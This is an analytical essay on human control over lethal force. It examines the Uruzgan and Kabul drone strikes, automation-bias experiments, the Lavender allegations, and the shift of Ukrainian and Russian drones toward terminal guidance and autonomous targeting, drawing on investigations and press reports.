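### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed at three in the morning near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted. Intercepted radio messages included calls for fighters to prepare an attack on the force. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed three vehicles driving towards the village.

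*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder 2021), published by Article 36, reconstructs the next four hours from the US Army's investigation documents, including a transcript of what a Predator drone's crew said to each other and over the radio. The gunship's crew could not tell whether the people in the vehicles were hostile, so the rules of engagement did not allow a direct attack. The ground controller, who coordinated aircraft for the team's commander, was ready to settle for fire in front of the vehicles to hold them back. Then the gunship's crew suggested that the Predator, which had a better camera, take a look.

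By then the controller had said that the vehicles were bad and that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The Predator crew's job was to find weapons, and nobody had asked them to find out who the people were.

The crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and image analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida. Below is some of what they saw, and what the crew and the controller concluded.

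| What they saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| People with no visible weapons, one of them with a cold patch across the chest | The men were hiding their weapons under their clothes |
| A scuffle beside one of the vehicles | The men might be using human shields |
| Passengers getting out to pray | This was certainly the Taliban force |
| At least one child, according to a screener | A teenager, perhaps, and anyone helping the men was guilty |
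| Vehicles turning west, away from the village | The convoy was moving round to attack from the side |

When a screener first reported a child at 5:37, the sensor operator swore and demanded a still picture. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. Two hours later, the pilot told the controller that the screeners had counted 21 "military-aged males", no women and two "possible" children. The screener had not used the word "possible" in the first report. The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, the screener agreed on "adolescents", and the controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. This exchange took about two minutes, and nothing on the ground changed during that time.

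At 8:46, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles on the ground commander's authority. The Predator did not fire. By then the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Khod and had been travelling west for almost three hours. The attack still counted as self-defence against an imminent threat, because under the US rules of engagement imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The helicopters stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25.

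The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban have persecuted. They had been driving together in the dark to get through Taliban territory safely, and the Americans watching them had read these precautions as signs of guilt. The passengers had no weapons, although the crew and the screeners had counted three rifles. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, while the US investigators identified 15 or 16.

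The official findings faulted the drone crew for reporting inaccurately and for ignoring or playing down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. They also found that command posts in Afghanistan had failed to analyse the situation. The ground commander had shown "tactical patience" by waiting for several hours, but lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were and which way they were going. In a separate investigation, Air Force general Robert Otto reached a similar conclusion, finding that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males" (quoted in Type Investigations, 2013).

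Holder goes further than the generals. In his reading, the Americans decided early that a strike was desirable, then searched for what the rules required them to find before they could carry it out, and explained away whatever did not fit. He does not think they knowingly misdescribed children as fighters. Before the strike, no one in the transcript raises the possibility that the passengers were not insurgents. Article 36 campaigns for new rules on weapons, so it has a reason to favour this conclusion, and Holder concedes that a single case cannot show how common the pattern is. But the official findings are consistent with his reading, and the army's investigators found no breach of the law or of the rules of engagement.

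### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The second strike came near the end of the US evacuation from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 civilians at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Kenneth McKenzie, the general in charge, said in a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021) that a white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in this intelligence.

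The Americans flew as many as six Reaper drones over a compound they linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 8:52 a white Corolla arrived. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. For the next eight hours, a strike cell in Qatar followed the car around the city. The car stopped at another compound, which turned out to contain an aid organisation's office. Men loaded the car with items the cell took for explosives.

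Each of these observations was ambiguous, and the cell interpreted them according to its belief that the car belonged to a bomber. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, told reporters that the bag was a computer bag, as was the one used in the airport attack. He thought the cell was reasonable to be interested in the car. After that, confirmation bias set in, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes.

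At 4:51 p.m., Ahmadi backed the car into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A single Hellfire missile hit it at 4:53. The cell had chosen that moment because the car was stationary, and had set the missile to explode inside it to limit harm to people nearby. The cell had reported two adult men at the scene, but the strike killed three men and seven children. The dead included three of Ahmadi's children and a two-year-old, according to a list published by CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict.

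McKenzie called the strike a mistake but "not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing, he said that his forces had not had the "luxury of time" to study the normal pattern of life around the target. The cell had watched the car for only two minutes in the courtyard where the victims died, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. When Said's team studied the video of those two minutes carefully and without time pressure, they found evidence of a child. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that one participant told investigators of learning, about 25 minutes after the strike, that civilians had been hidden from view in the courtyard.

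The U.S. Department of Defense's official summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the mistaken strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The teams operating the drones could give the strike cell additional context only through a secure chat. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, who led the investigation, found no violation of the law of war. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that he also thought the timeline had made it hard to do the careful analysis that might have caught the error.

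### Which parts of control failed

No software chose a target in either case, and the five questions from the previous section show where the control was weak.

The worst failures were of information. In Uruzgan, the commander who approved the strike did not know that the screeners had explicitly reported children, or that the convoy was driving away. In Kabul, the people who approved the strike did not know that there were children in the courtyard. The information was available in both cases. A screener in Florida had seen a child three hours before the Uruzgan strike, and a child was visible on the Kabul video. This is a difficulty for Ekelhof's view that control can be spread across a whole military organisation. It can be, but only if observations reach the person who decides without anyone altering them to fit the plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition was not met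 either, because part of the system detected an overwhelming reason to stop and the rest did not respond.

It is harder to judge how much having more time adds to an operator's control. The commander in Uruzgan had several hours, but they did not help because the crew spent them collecting evidence for one conclusion. A long watch can even make the crew's judgment worse, because they can take each ambiguous movement as further support for what they already believe and become more confident than the evidence justifies. In Kabul, the cell became confident about the car over hours of watching, and the two minutes in the courtyard were too short to change that.

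Both teams could have stopped at any point before firing, but they saw no reason to. The weapons also did what their operators expected. The Kabul missile hit the car it was aimed at and exploded where it was supposed to, so the strike would have scored well on a test of the machine's reliability alone.

McKenzie said he was "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, but the Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone. After Uruzgan, the US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. In both cases the people who had decided could be named, but each had relied on someone else's description.

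Both strikes were also meant to protect American troops. The crew in Nevada and the cell in Qatar were in no danger themselves, but they were afraid for people who were. Remote operation removes operators' fear for their own safety, but not the fear of being the one who watched a car bomb drive up to the gate and did nothing.

People nearby would not necessarily have done better. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan were on the scene, and they attacked relying on what others had told them. The two cases are also a poor sample. They are known in such detail because they went badly and officials investigated them, while a crew that watched for six hours and decided not to shoot would leave little public record. Holder asks armies to release the records of uneventful operations as well, which is probably the only way to find out how often a remote crew's patience saves someone.

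### What the work does to judgement

Watching people closely and then killing them affects operators, and some of the ways they cope could affect what they notice. *«Μην κοιτάτε τον εχθρό στο πρόσωπο»* ("Don't look the enemy in the face"), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, summarizes the Kyiv Independent's interviews with several former Ukrainian drone operators. One, Dmytro Khavinsky, had a rule never to look at a soldier's face before the final hit, because he might remember it for the rest of his life. He found that seeing the result on a screen made the killing somewhat easier to live with.

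Looking away from a person's face and hands makes sense as a way to protect the pilot. But the face and hands might also show the pilot that the person is trying to surrender or is not a soldier. A habit of looking away could weaken the last check before the strike, even though the pilot still has full control of the drone.

Others described something closer to enthusiasm. A 28-year-old operator compared hitting an enemy to winning a point in a video game, and said the crew's excitement was a form of psychological defence. A former company commander had treated a wounded Russian prisoner in 2022, but said his ability to see the enemy as human had fallen to zero after he watched his best friend die beside him. Unlike most crews in Nevada, operators near the front have seen their friends die. The commander's hatred came from being close to the fighting, so his case does not fit the common worry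 that distance makes killing too easy.

These are a few people's memories, and none of them describes killing someone by mistake. Peter Lee, a professor who has studied British Reaper crews, told the Kyiv Independent that the psychological harm may appear only years later, and that operators' reactions depend partly on how much empathy they have. The interviews can't show whether detachment or distress leads to more errors. That would require studies of actual targeting decisions.

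### Approving what a machine proposes

The commander at Khod approved a strike based on a description he could not check. An operator who approves a target proposed by software is in a similar position. Bode and Huelss (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* that such operators often have no other information with which to contest the output, so a right of veto gives them little control. They call this a cognitive distance, in addition to the physical one. They base their argument on cases, including an error by a Patriot air-defence battery in 2003, and do not measure how often operators defer to the software.

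Experiments can test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

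People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to following the machine. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore leave an operator with the level of knowledge at which automation bias is strongest. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and none of the training that an air-defence crew receives, and the AI tools they had in mind were those of several years ago.

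In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task that more closely resembled a drone strike. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols that marked each one as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, about two times in three in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

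Holbrook's participants had to decide from memory and could not look again, so some deference to the robot was understandable. But a hurried operator may not be able to look again either, which makes the experiment more relevant to that situation. The experiment also shows the limits of a popular remedy, having people form their own opinion before they see the machine's. The participants had done this, and most of them abandoned their opinion when the robot disagreed.

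The best-known allegation that this has happened in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender used data on Gaza's residents to identify suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew from an earlier check of a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

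At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught hardly any of them.

The Israeli military denies this account and says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives.

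The two sides disagree more about what the officers did than about what the software does. An analyst who checks each name against independent sources has information and time, and can refuse. An officer who only checks for a male voice has little more control than the person in Horowitz and Scharre's thought experiment, who fires whenever a light bulb goes on. The analyst and the officer could be following the same written procedure, so a rule that requires only human approval would not distinguish between them. A rule might do better if it made armies record how long each approval took, what the person looked at and how often anyone rejected a proposal. An officer who has never rejected a proposal may have received only excellent ones, but more likely was not checking them.

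A more recent case may eventually provide better evidence. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its inquiry in mid-October, and officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports. How the target was approved is therefore not officially established, and unnamed sources emphasise different problems. Some told the Los Angeles Times that staff had expected Maven, the software they used to assemble the targets, to flag outdated intelligence. Others told CNN that the targeting systems had carried warnings about outdated records and that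 commanders had approved some strikes anyway, as Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays. Both accounts may be true, but the first would be a case of automation bias, while in the second commanders would have overridden a correct warning.

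## Why protecting soldiers leads armies to automate

The Taliban could not jam the Predator's link over Uruzgan or reach its crew in Nevada. In Ukraine, both armies jam links all along the front and try to kill drone operators. Each step in the table below responds to a danger or a practical problem, but after the last one, a person may no longer choose the particular target.

| Step | Whose danger changes | What happens to the human decision |
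|---|---|---|
| The crew leaves the vehicle and controls it by radio | The crew's danger falls | People make the same decisions from somewhere else |
| The enemy jams the link and hunts the operators | The operators' danger rises again | Nothing changes, but many attacks fail |
| Software flies the last stretch | It falls for infantry who need the strike, and slightly for the drone team | The last sure chance to break off moves back from the impact to the moment of lock-on |
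| One person supervises several machines | It falls for the operators whom the army no longer needs near the front | Steering disappears, and each machine gets less attention |
| The weapon needs no link | It falls for the launch team, which can leave and sends no signal | A person chooses a fixed target before launch, or nobody chooses the particular target |

Armies do not always take these steps in order, and they can stop partway. Ukraine's official policy stops before software chooses targets.

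### Out of the vehicle and onto the radio

Ukraine is short of soldiers and would rather lose machines than people. Since about the summer of 2025, it has lost more equipment at the front than Russia has. *Z-bloger wypunktował dronową elitę Putina*, on the Polish site Forsal, relays an explanation from Jakub Janovsky, an analyst associated with Oryx, a blog that documents equipment losses. Russian troops near the front travel mostly by motorcycle, golf cart or car, while Ukrainians still use armoured vehicles because their priority is to protect soldiers from drones. Ukrainians also increasingly use ground robots to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and Russian drones attack these too. Each robot destroyed adds to Ukraine's equipment losses, but if it replaced a driver, it kept a soldier out of danger.

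Taking the driver out of a vehicle does not change any decision about the use of force, but it makes the vehicle depend on its communications link to the operator. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that jamming in Ukraine is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. The company that provides a link can also cut it. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops had been using without authorisation, and the Russians then relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

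Automation is only one possible response to jamming. Mesh networks and the fibre-optic cables that some drones trail behind them are meant to preserve the link to the operator, without changing which decisions humans make.

### The hunt for drone teams

Jamming costs an army drones. The greater danger to its people is that a radio transmission can reveal where the operator is.

Russian forces use missiles, glide bombs and artillery against the positions of drone operators, according to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN's *«Піхота з дронами»* ("Infantry with drones", 2026), which relays interviews by Business Insider. One Ukrainian pilot said that when the enemy spots an operator, it uses every kind of weapon it has. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics said the Russians now treat the operators of drones and ground robots as higher-priority targets than assault troops.

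Russia created a drone unit called Rubicon in the summer of 2024. It has about 5,000 people and hunts drone operators up to ten kilometres behind the front, according to the Czech site Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, which draws on a Financial Times analysis. A Ukrainian pilot named Dmytro, who used to attack from the relative safety of a bunker, now hides from Russian drones and sometimes has to shoot at them with a rifle. He said operators have become such important targets because they are much harder to replace than drones.

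By Russian figures, Rubicon has carried out more than 24,500 strikes. Forsal relays a Russian blogger's breakdown of the hits the unit has published. In it, more than half the hits were on uncrewed systems (36.7 percent) or communications and reconnaissance equipment (16.7 percent), and 6.6 percent were on soldiers in the open. Forsal warns that the unit's statistics are probably inflated. They also count equipment, so they don't measure how many operators the unit has killed. Some of the field fortifications counted may have sheltered drone teams.

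Another pro-war Russian blog called the breakdown "very worrying" because, by its count, about 30 percent of the targets that Ukrainian drones hit are people. It said Russian drone units should concentrate on soldiers, because building a tank is far easier than training an infantryman.

Ukraine also hunts drone operators. Obozrevatel's *Потери России в войне* (2026) cites a Ukrainian project's database that records 1,853 Russian drone operators killed or wounded between February 2022 and 1 January 2026, and says the losses have risen fast since 2024. The count is incomplete, partly because the Russian army often transfers operators to assault units and then records their deaths as infantry losses. The project also has a motive to publicise the figure, because it wants to deter Russians who think drone units are safe from joining them. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria,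 2026) reports that the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, Andrii Biletskyi, said in October 2026 that his troops had used drones without limit against every Rubicon position they found and that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply, though this is one side's account of its own operation.

These figures show that remote operation has not taken small-drone teams out of danger, though calculating an operator's chance of being killed would also require knowing how many operators there are. A former operator quoted by UNIAN calls the teams "infantry with drones". They stay near the front to keep a stable connection. The army wants to move them back, which requires either a better connection or a weapon that depends on it less.

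### The last 500 metres

Terminal guidance makes a weapon less dependent on its link to the pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such drones. A pilot steers the drone towards a car driven by an employee and selects the car on the screen. A red flash shows that the software has locked on. The pilot then lets go of the control stick, and the drone follows the car by itself. The software takes control for the last 500 metres of a flight. The company says its drones are hard to jam and that a human always selects the target.

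In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced its first large test of drones with AI terminal guidance under a single scenario. According to Censor.NET's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock onto it from at least 500 metres away, then hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry's testers recommended their products for purchase.

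These criteria measure whether a drone can hit a vehicle. As published, they do not include tests with a civilian car next to the target or an order to break off after lock-on. A drone that followed the wrong vehicle whenever two crossed paths could have passed if the test used only one vehicle.

The ministry also said that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, and the figure doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because ten times as many drones with the same accuracy would produce the same increase. Still, the figure fits the ministry's other plans. In August it said that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 kinds of systems with AI and machine vision to hit targets, and that it wanted every drone at the front to have both, as Censor.NET's *Від навігації до ураження цілей* (2026) reports.

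At 100 kilometres an hour, the software flies the drone alone over the last 500 metres for 18 seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour it would take 30 seconds, and at 150 it would take 12. While the link holds, the pilot may still be able to turn the drone away, if the design allows it. If jamming cuts the link just after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack for the whole 18 seconds.

Before terminal guidance, losing the link usually ended the attack. This was a poor safeguard, since a drone that drifts off can land on anyone, but it meant that a drone rarely finished an attack that nobody was watching. With terminal guidance, the drone continues the attack after losing the link, so the pilot's last decision in effect comes at lock-on instead of at impact.

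In the 18 seconds between lock-on and impact, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres, so a person who was well clear of a parked truck at lock-on can be beside it at impact. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in that time, and the drone follows it. Like an artillery shell, a locked-on drone can't be called back, but the shell doesn't follow a moving target.

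On the other hand, the software makes the drone more likely to hit what the pilot chose. A pilot whose picture breaks up in the last seconds may hit the house next to the truck. Which effect is larger depends on how often people or vehicles move into the drone's path in those seconds, and that differs greatly between a town and a track between trenches.

Locking on from farther away would leave more time between the pilot's decision and the strike. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, without an operator") quotes someone praising software that puts a square around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not even have seen it. Locking on at that distance would double the 18 seconds to 36. The pilot would also be confirming a target that the software had found, with the risks of automation bias.

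Terminal guidance probably helps the infantry most, because they need the strike to arrive despite the jamming. It does less for the drone team. In the ministry's test, a pilot still had to be able to fly up to 1.5 of the two kilometres. On a ten-kilometre flight, software that takes over for the last 500 metres would replace the pilot for only 5 percent of the way. The team has to keep its radio link for the rest, and the enemy can look for the team all that time. The team benefits mainly because, if more drones hit, it needs fewer flights to destroy the same number of targets.

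### From driver to dispatcher

Each remotely operated machine normally needs at least one person to steer it. If the machines steer themselves, one person can supervise several, so the army can keep fewer people near the front.

Ukraine's "Lava" regiment of uncrewed systems has tried a self-driving ground robot on a combat supply mission. According to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*, the robot drove itself for 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route, and a human took over for a single stretch of 1.4 kilometres. Laser scanners had mapped the route beforehand. The operator could change the route or set the speed for particular sections, but did not have to steer continuously. The regiment says the robot depends much less on a constant Starlink connection, and that nobody had used such technology in combat before. It wants one dispatcher to supervise several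 robots, and plans to use the same technology to evacuate the wounded.

This is the regiment's own account of one run, on a route that someone had to scan first. Even so, it supports the view that protecting soldiers need not weaken control over force. The robot took over only the human decisions about steering round holes and bends. It carried supplies, and a wrong turn would have meant losing them and perhaps the robot.

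With weapons, however, the same arrangement can leave the supervisor too little time to judge each attack. If one person supervised five armed drones and all of them entered the last 18 seconds together, the supervisor would have 3.6 seconds for each, and would have to approve the attacks earlier or leave most of them to the software. Hindustan Times reports that in January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, which can plan their own flight paths when jammed, according to a researcher at a Chinese military university. A soldier who can direct that many aircraft still cannot examine a target for each one.

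Supervisors may also have little reason to object. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He thinks that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority, and that a pilot who disagrees with it and turns out to be right changes nothing. His claim is too sweeping for a pilot who picks one truck and watches it for several minutes, but it is more plausible for a person with dozens of machines and a queue of proposals.

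### No link at all

A drone that flies without a link to its operator gives the enemy no control signal to jam or to trace back to the operator. The launch team can leave as soon as the drone is in the air, which is their largest gain in safety since remote control took soldiers out of the vehicle.

A person can still choose the target for a drone that will fly without a link to its operator. They can pick a bridge or a fuel depot before launch, and the drone can find its way there by comparing the ground below with stored maps, as some Ukrainian drones already do when satellite navigation fails. Cruise missiles have worked in a similar way for decades. Moving targets are harder because nobody can say before launch exactly where a truck will be ten minutes later. A drone without a link has to search for the truck, and if it searches for any truck, the software chooses which one to hit.

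#### The Ukrainian test

Ukraine appears to have tried this once near Bakhmut, about two years before the test became public. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported it in June, on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who supplied the technology. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), from the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas, describes the report in detail. The soldiers programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes, then switch on a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The soldiers had no connection to the drones and received no video. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy everything they found in that area.

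Nobody could see what the ten drones had attacked, so soldiers afterwards sent piloted drones to look. They found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and one truck, and concluded that the ten drones had hit them.

The evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy says he was not present, has not named the unit, and has no recording of the attack. He also makes drones. When journalists asked him about fuller autonomy for the interceptors he is developing, he said he would very much like it, according to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (2026). The defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. But the story does not make Ukraine look good, and a manufacturer would have little reason to invent a test in which nobody could tell what the product had hit.

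If the account is accurate, the search began about ten minutes after the last human decision, a gap more than 30 times as long as in the 18-second case. With terminal guidance, a person knows what the drone is going to hit but may not know what has moved next to it. The soldiers near Bakhmut did not know what would be hit or what was near it. A medic or civilian in the area would have been protected only if the model had learned to ignore them, and the soldiers could have discovered a mistake only by inspecting the ground afterwards.

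Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous attacks and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Kokhanovskyy says the authorities are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax these rules. Ukrainian Major Danylo Polozhukhno told New Scientist that his regiment's drones can lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the regiment does not use systems that select and attack targets by themselves.

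But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine spent recent months testing a fully autonomous AI system in occupied Crimea. He said it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026). The tests seem inconsistent with a ban, unless the ban covers only regular use. The ministry's wording also varies. In August it said that a human makes the final decision on choosing and hitting the target. In September it said only that a human decides on "use", which could mean just launching an autonomous drone.

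#### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case so far is Russian. On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. One hit the wall of a building near a petrol station and exploded close to people sheltering there. Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died of their injuries.

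The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code, which showed what kinds of targets its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone was probably heading for the station's propane tanks.

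The accounts differ on how much the operators chose. Hindustan Times says they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says they directed it to a specific petrol station, where the software picked the object to hit. If the second account is right, the operators left the software a smaller choice, unless the drone would also have attacked a propane tank it detected in the next street. In that case, they had chosen only where it would start looking.

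On either version, the worst decision may have been made by the people who sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, which is ordinarily a civilian object, and not by the software. The drone killed these three people because it failed to get round a building, which is a failure of flying rather than recognition. Without a working link, no pilot had the chance to see the building, or the people beside it, and turn away. A pilot willing to attack a petrol station in a city might have carried on anyway.

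Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, whose country is a party to the war. But the reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS believes that, if the findings hold, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

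### Why the two kinds of drone look alike

To someone on the ground, a drone that has lost its link to the operator and is in its last 18 seconds of terminal guidance looks like an autonomous drone. Both are small aircraft that send no signal and steer themselves towards an object.

Inspecting the hardware reveals little more, since the only difference may be in the software. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that such image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly to a target on its own. His company also sells its terminal guidance as a module that other manufacturers' drones can carry. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade describe a drone called Bumblebee, which uses AI to pick out and lock onto a particular target and can work with or without a pilot.

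Whether a drone has an antenna is also poor evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna might have been following a programmed route. A drone can also have a link that nobody uses. In Zaporizhzhia the strongest evidence was the code, which the specialists could read only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. An army that wanted to hide what its drones do could presumably encrypt their code.

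If a drone can attack either under remote control or autonomously, even its code may not show which mode the operators used in a given attack. That information is in the launching unit's orders and records. Outsiders would therefore have trouble catching an army that broke a ban on autonomous attacks, and an army that respected the ban would have trouble proving it. Each side can suspect that the other already lets its drones attack autonomously, which is a reason to prepare to do the same.

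### Force protection and the other motives

Armies often present automation as a way to save soldiers' lives, but they have at least four other reasons for it. One way to separate these from protecting soldiers is to ask which reasons would remain if every operator were already perfectly safe.

Even if pilots were safe, armies would still have a reason to automate drones: improving their hit rate, since jamming wastes drones. The company The Fourth Law says that its autonomy module raises hit rates two to five times.

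Cost also gives armies a reason to automate. The company says that its module starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. Its least favourable figures, twice the hits for 20 percent more money, would cut the cost of each hit by 40 percent, and its most favourable would cut it by 78 percent. These figures come from the seller, but even a much smaller improvement would pay for itself, even if it made no soldier safer.

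The shortage of soldiers is harder to separate from force protection, because an army short of people has a practical as well as a moral reason to keep them alive. Aktuálně.cz reports that Rubicon has enough staff to change teams every five hours, while Ukrainian units are exhausted. The shortage would give Ukraine a reason to assign several robots to each dispatcher even if dispatchers were never killed.

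Russia also seems to be moving towards autonomy, having apparently sent drones without a link into Zaporizhzhia. About 550,000 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine by August 2026, according to a Financial Times estimate cited by Obozrevatel. An army that accepts losses on that scale is unlikely to be automating out of concern for its soldiers in general, although it may well want to keep its trained operators. The wish to protect soldiers can therefore explain part of the movement towards autonomy, particularly in Ukraine, but armies with little of that wish are moving the same way. Better protection for drone teams would remove only one of the reasons for automating.

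The last motive is speed. Azhnyuk told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days, and that Ukraine would lose if it refused to use AI for decisions while its enemy used it. He sells such systems, and much of the delay comes from finding the target, which software can help with without choosing what to attack. The defence ministry says its software takes 2.2 seconds to find a vehicle in drone video. If a commander then takes a minute to approve the strike, the army keeps most of the time it saved. Anthony King, a war scholar at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026).

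An attack on a truck or a dugout can usually wait a minute. Azhnyuk's argument is much stronger when the target is a rocket that will land on a base before a person can understand the warning.

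## Defensive weapons that fire faster than people can decide

Armies and navies have let software fire at incoming weapons since the 1980s, and few governments object. These systems protect the people near them. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is a US warship's last defence against missiles that its other weapons have missed. A land version shoots at rockets and mortar shells heading for a base. Patriot, a US Army system of radars and missile launchers, defends a wider area against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Aegis does the same for warships. Some tanks have active protection systems that detect an incoming grenade or missile and destroy it just before it hits. Counter-drone weapons include guns, jammers and lasers. Some need a soldier to aim them, while others can find and follow a drone by themselves.

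### What people set and what they can still stop

John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes for Patriot. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the software detects and classifies an object but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can abort the interceptor missile in flight, which is impossible with a burst from a gun. The two modes correspond roughly to L3 and L4 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale.

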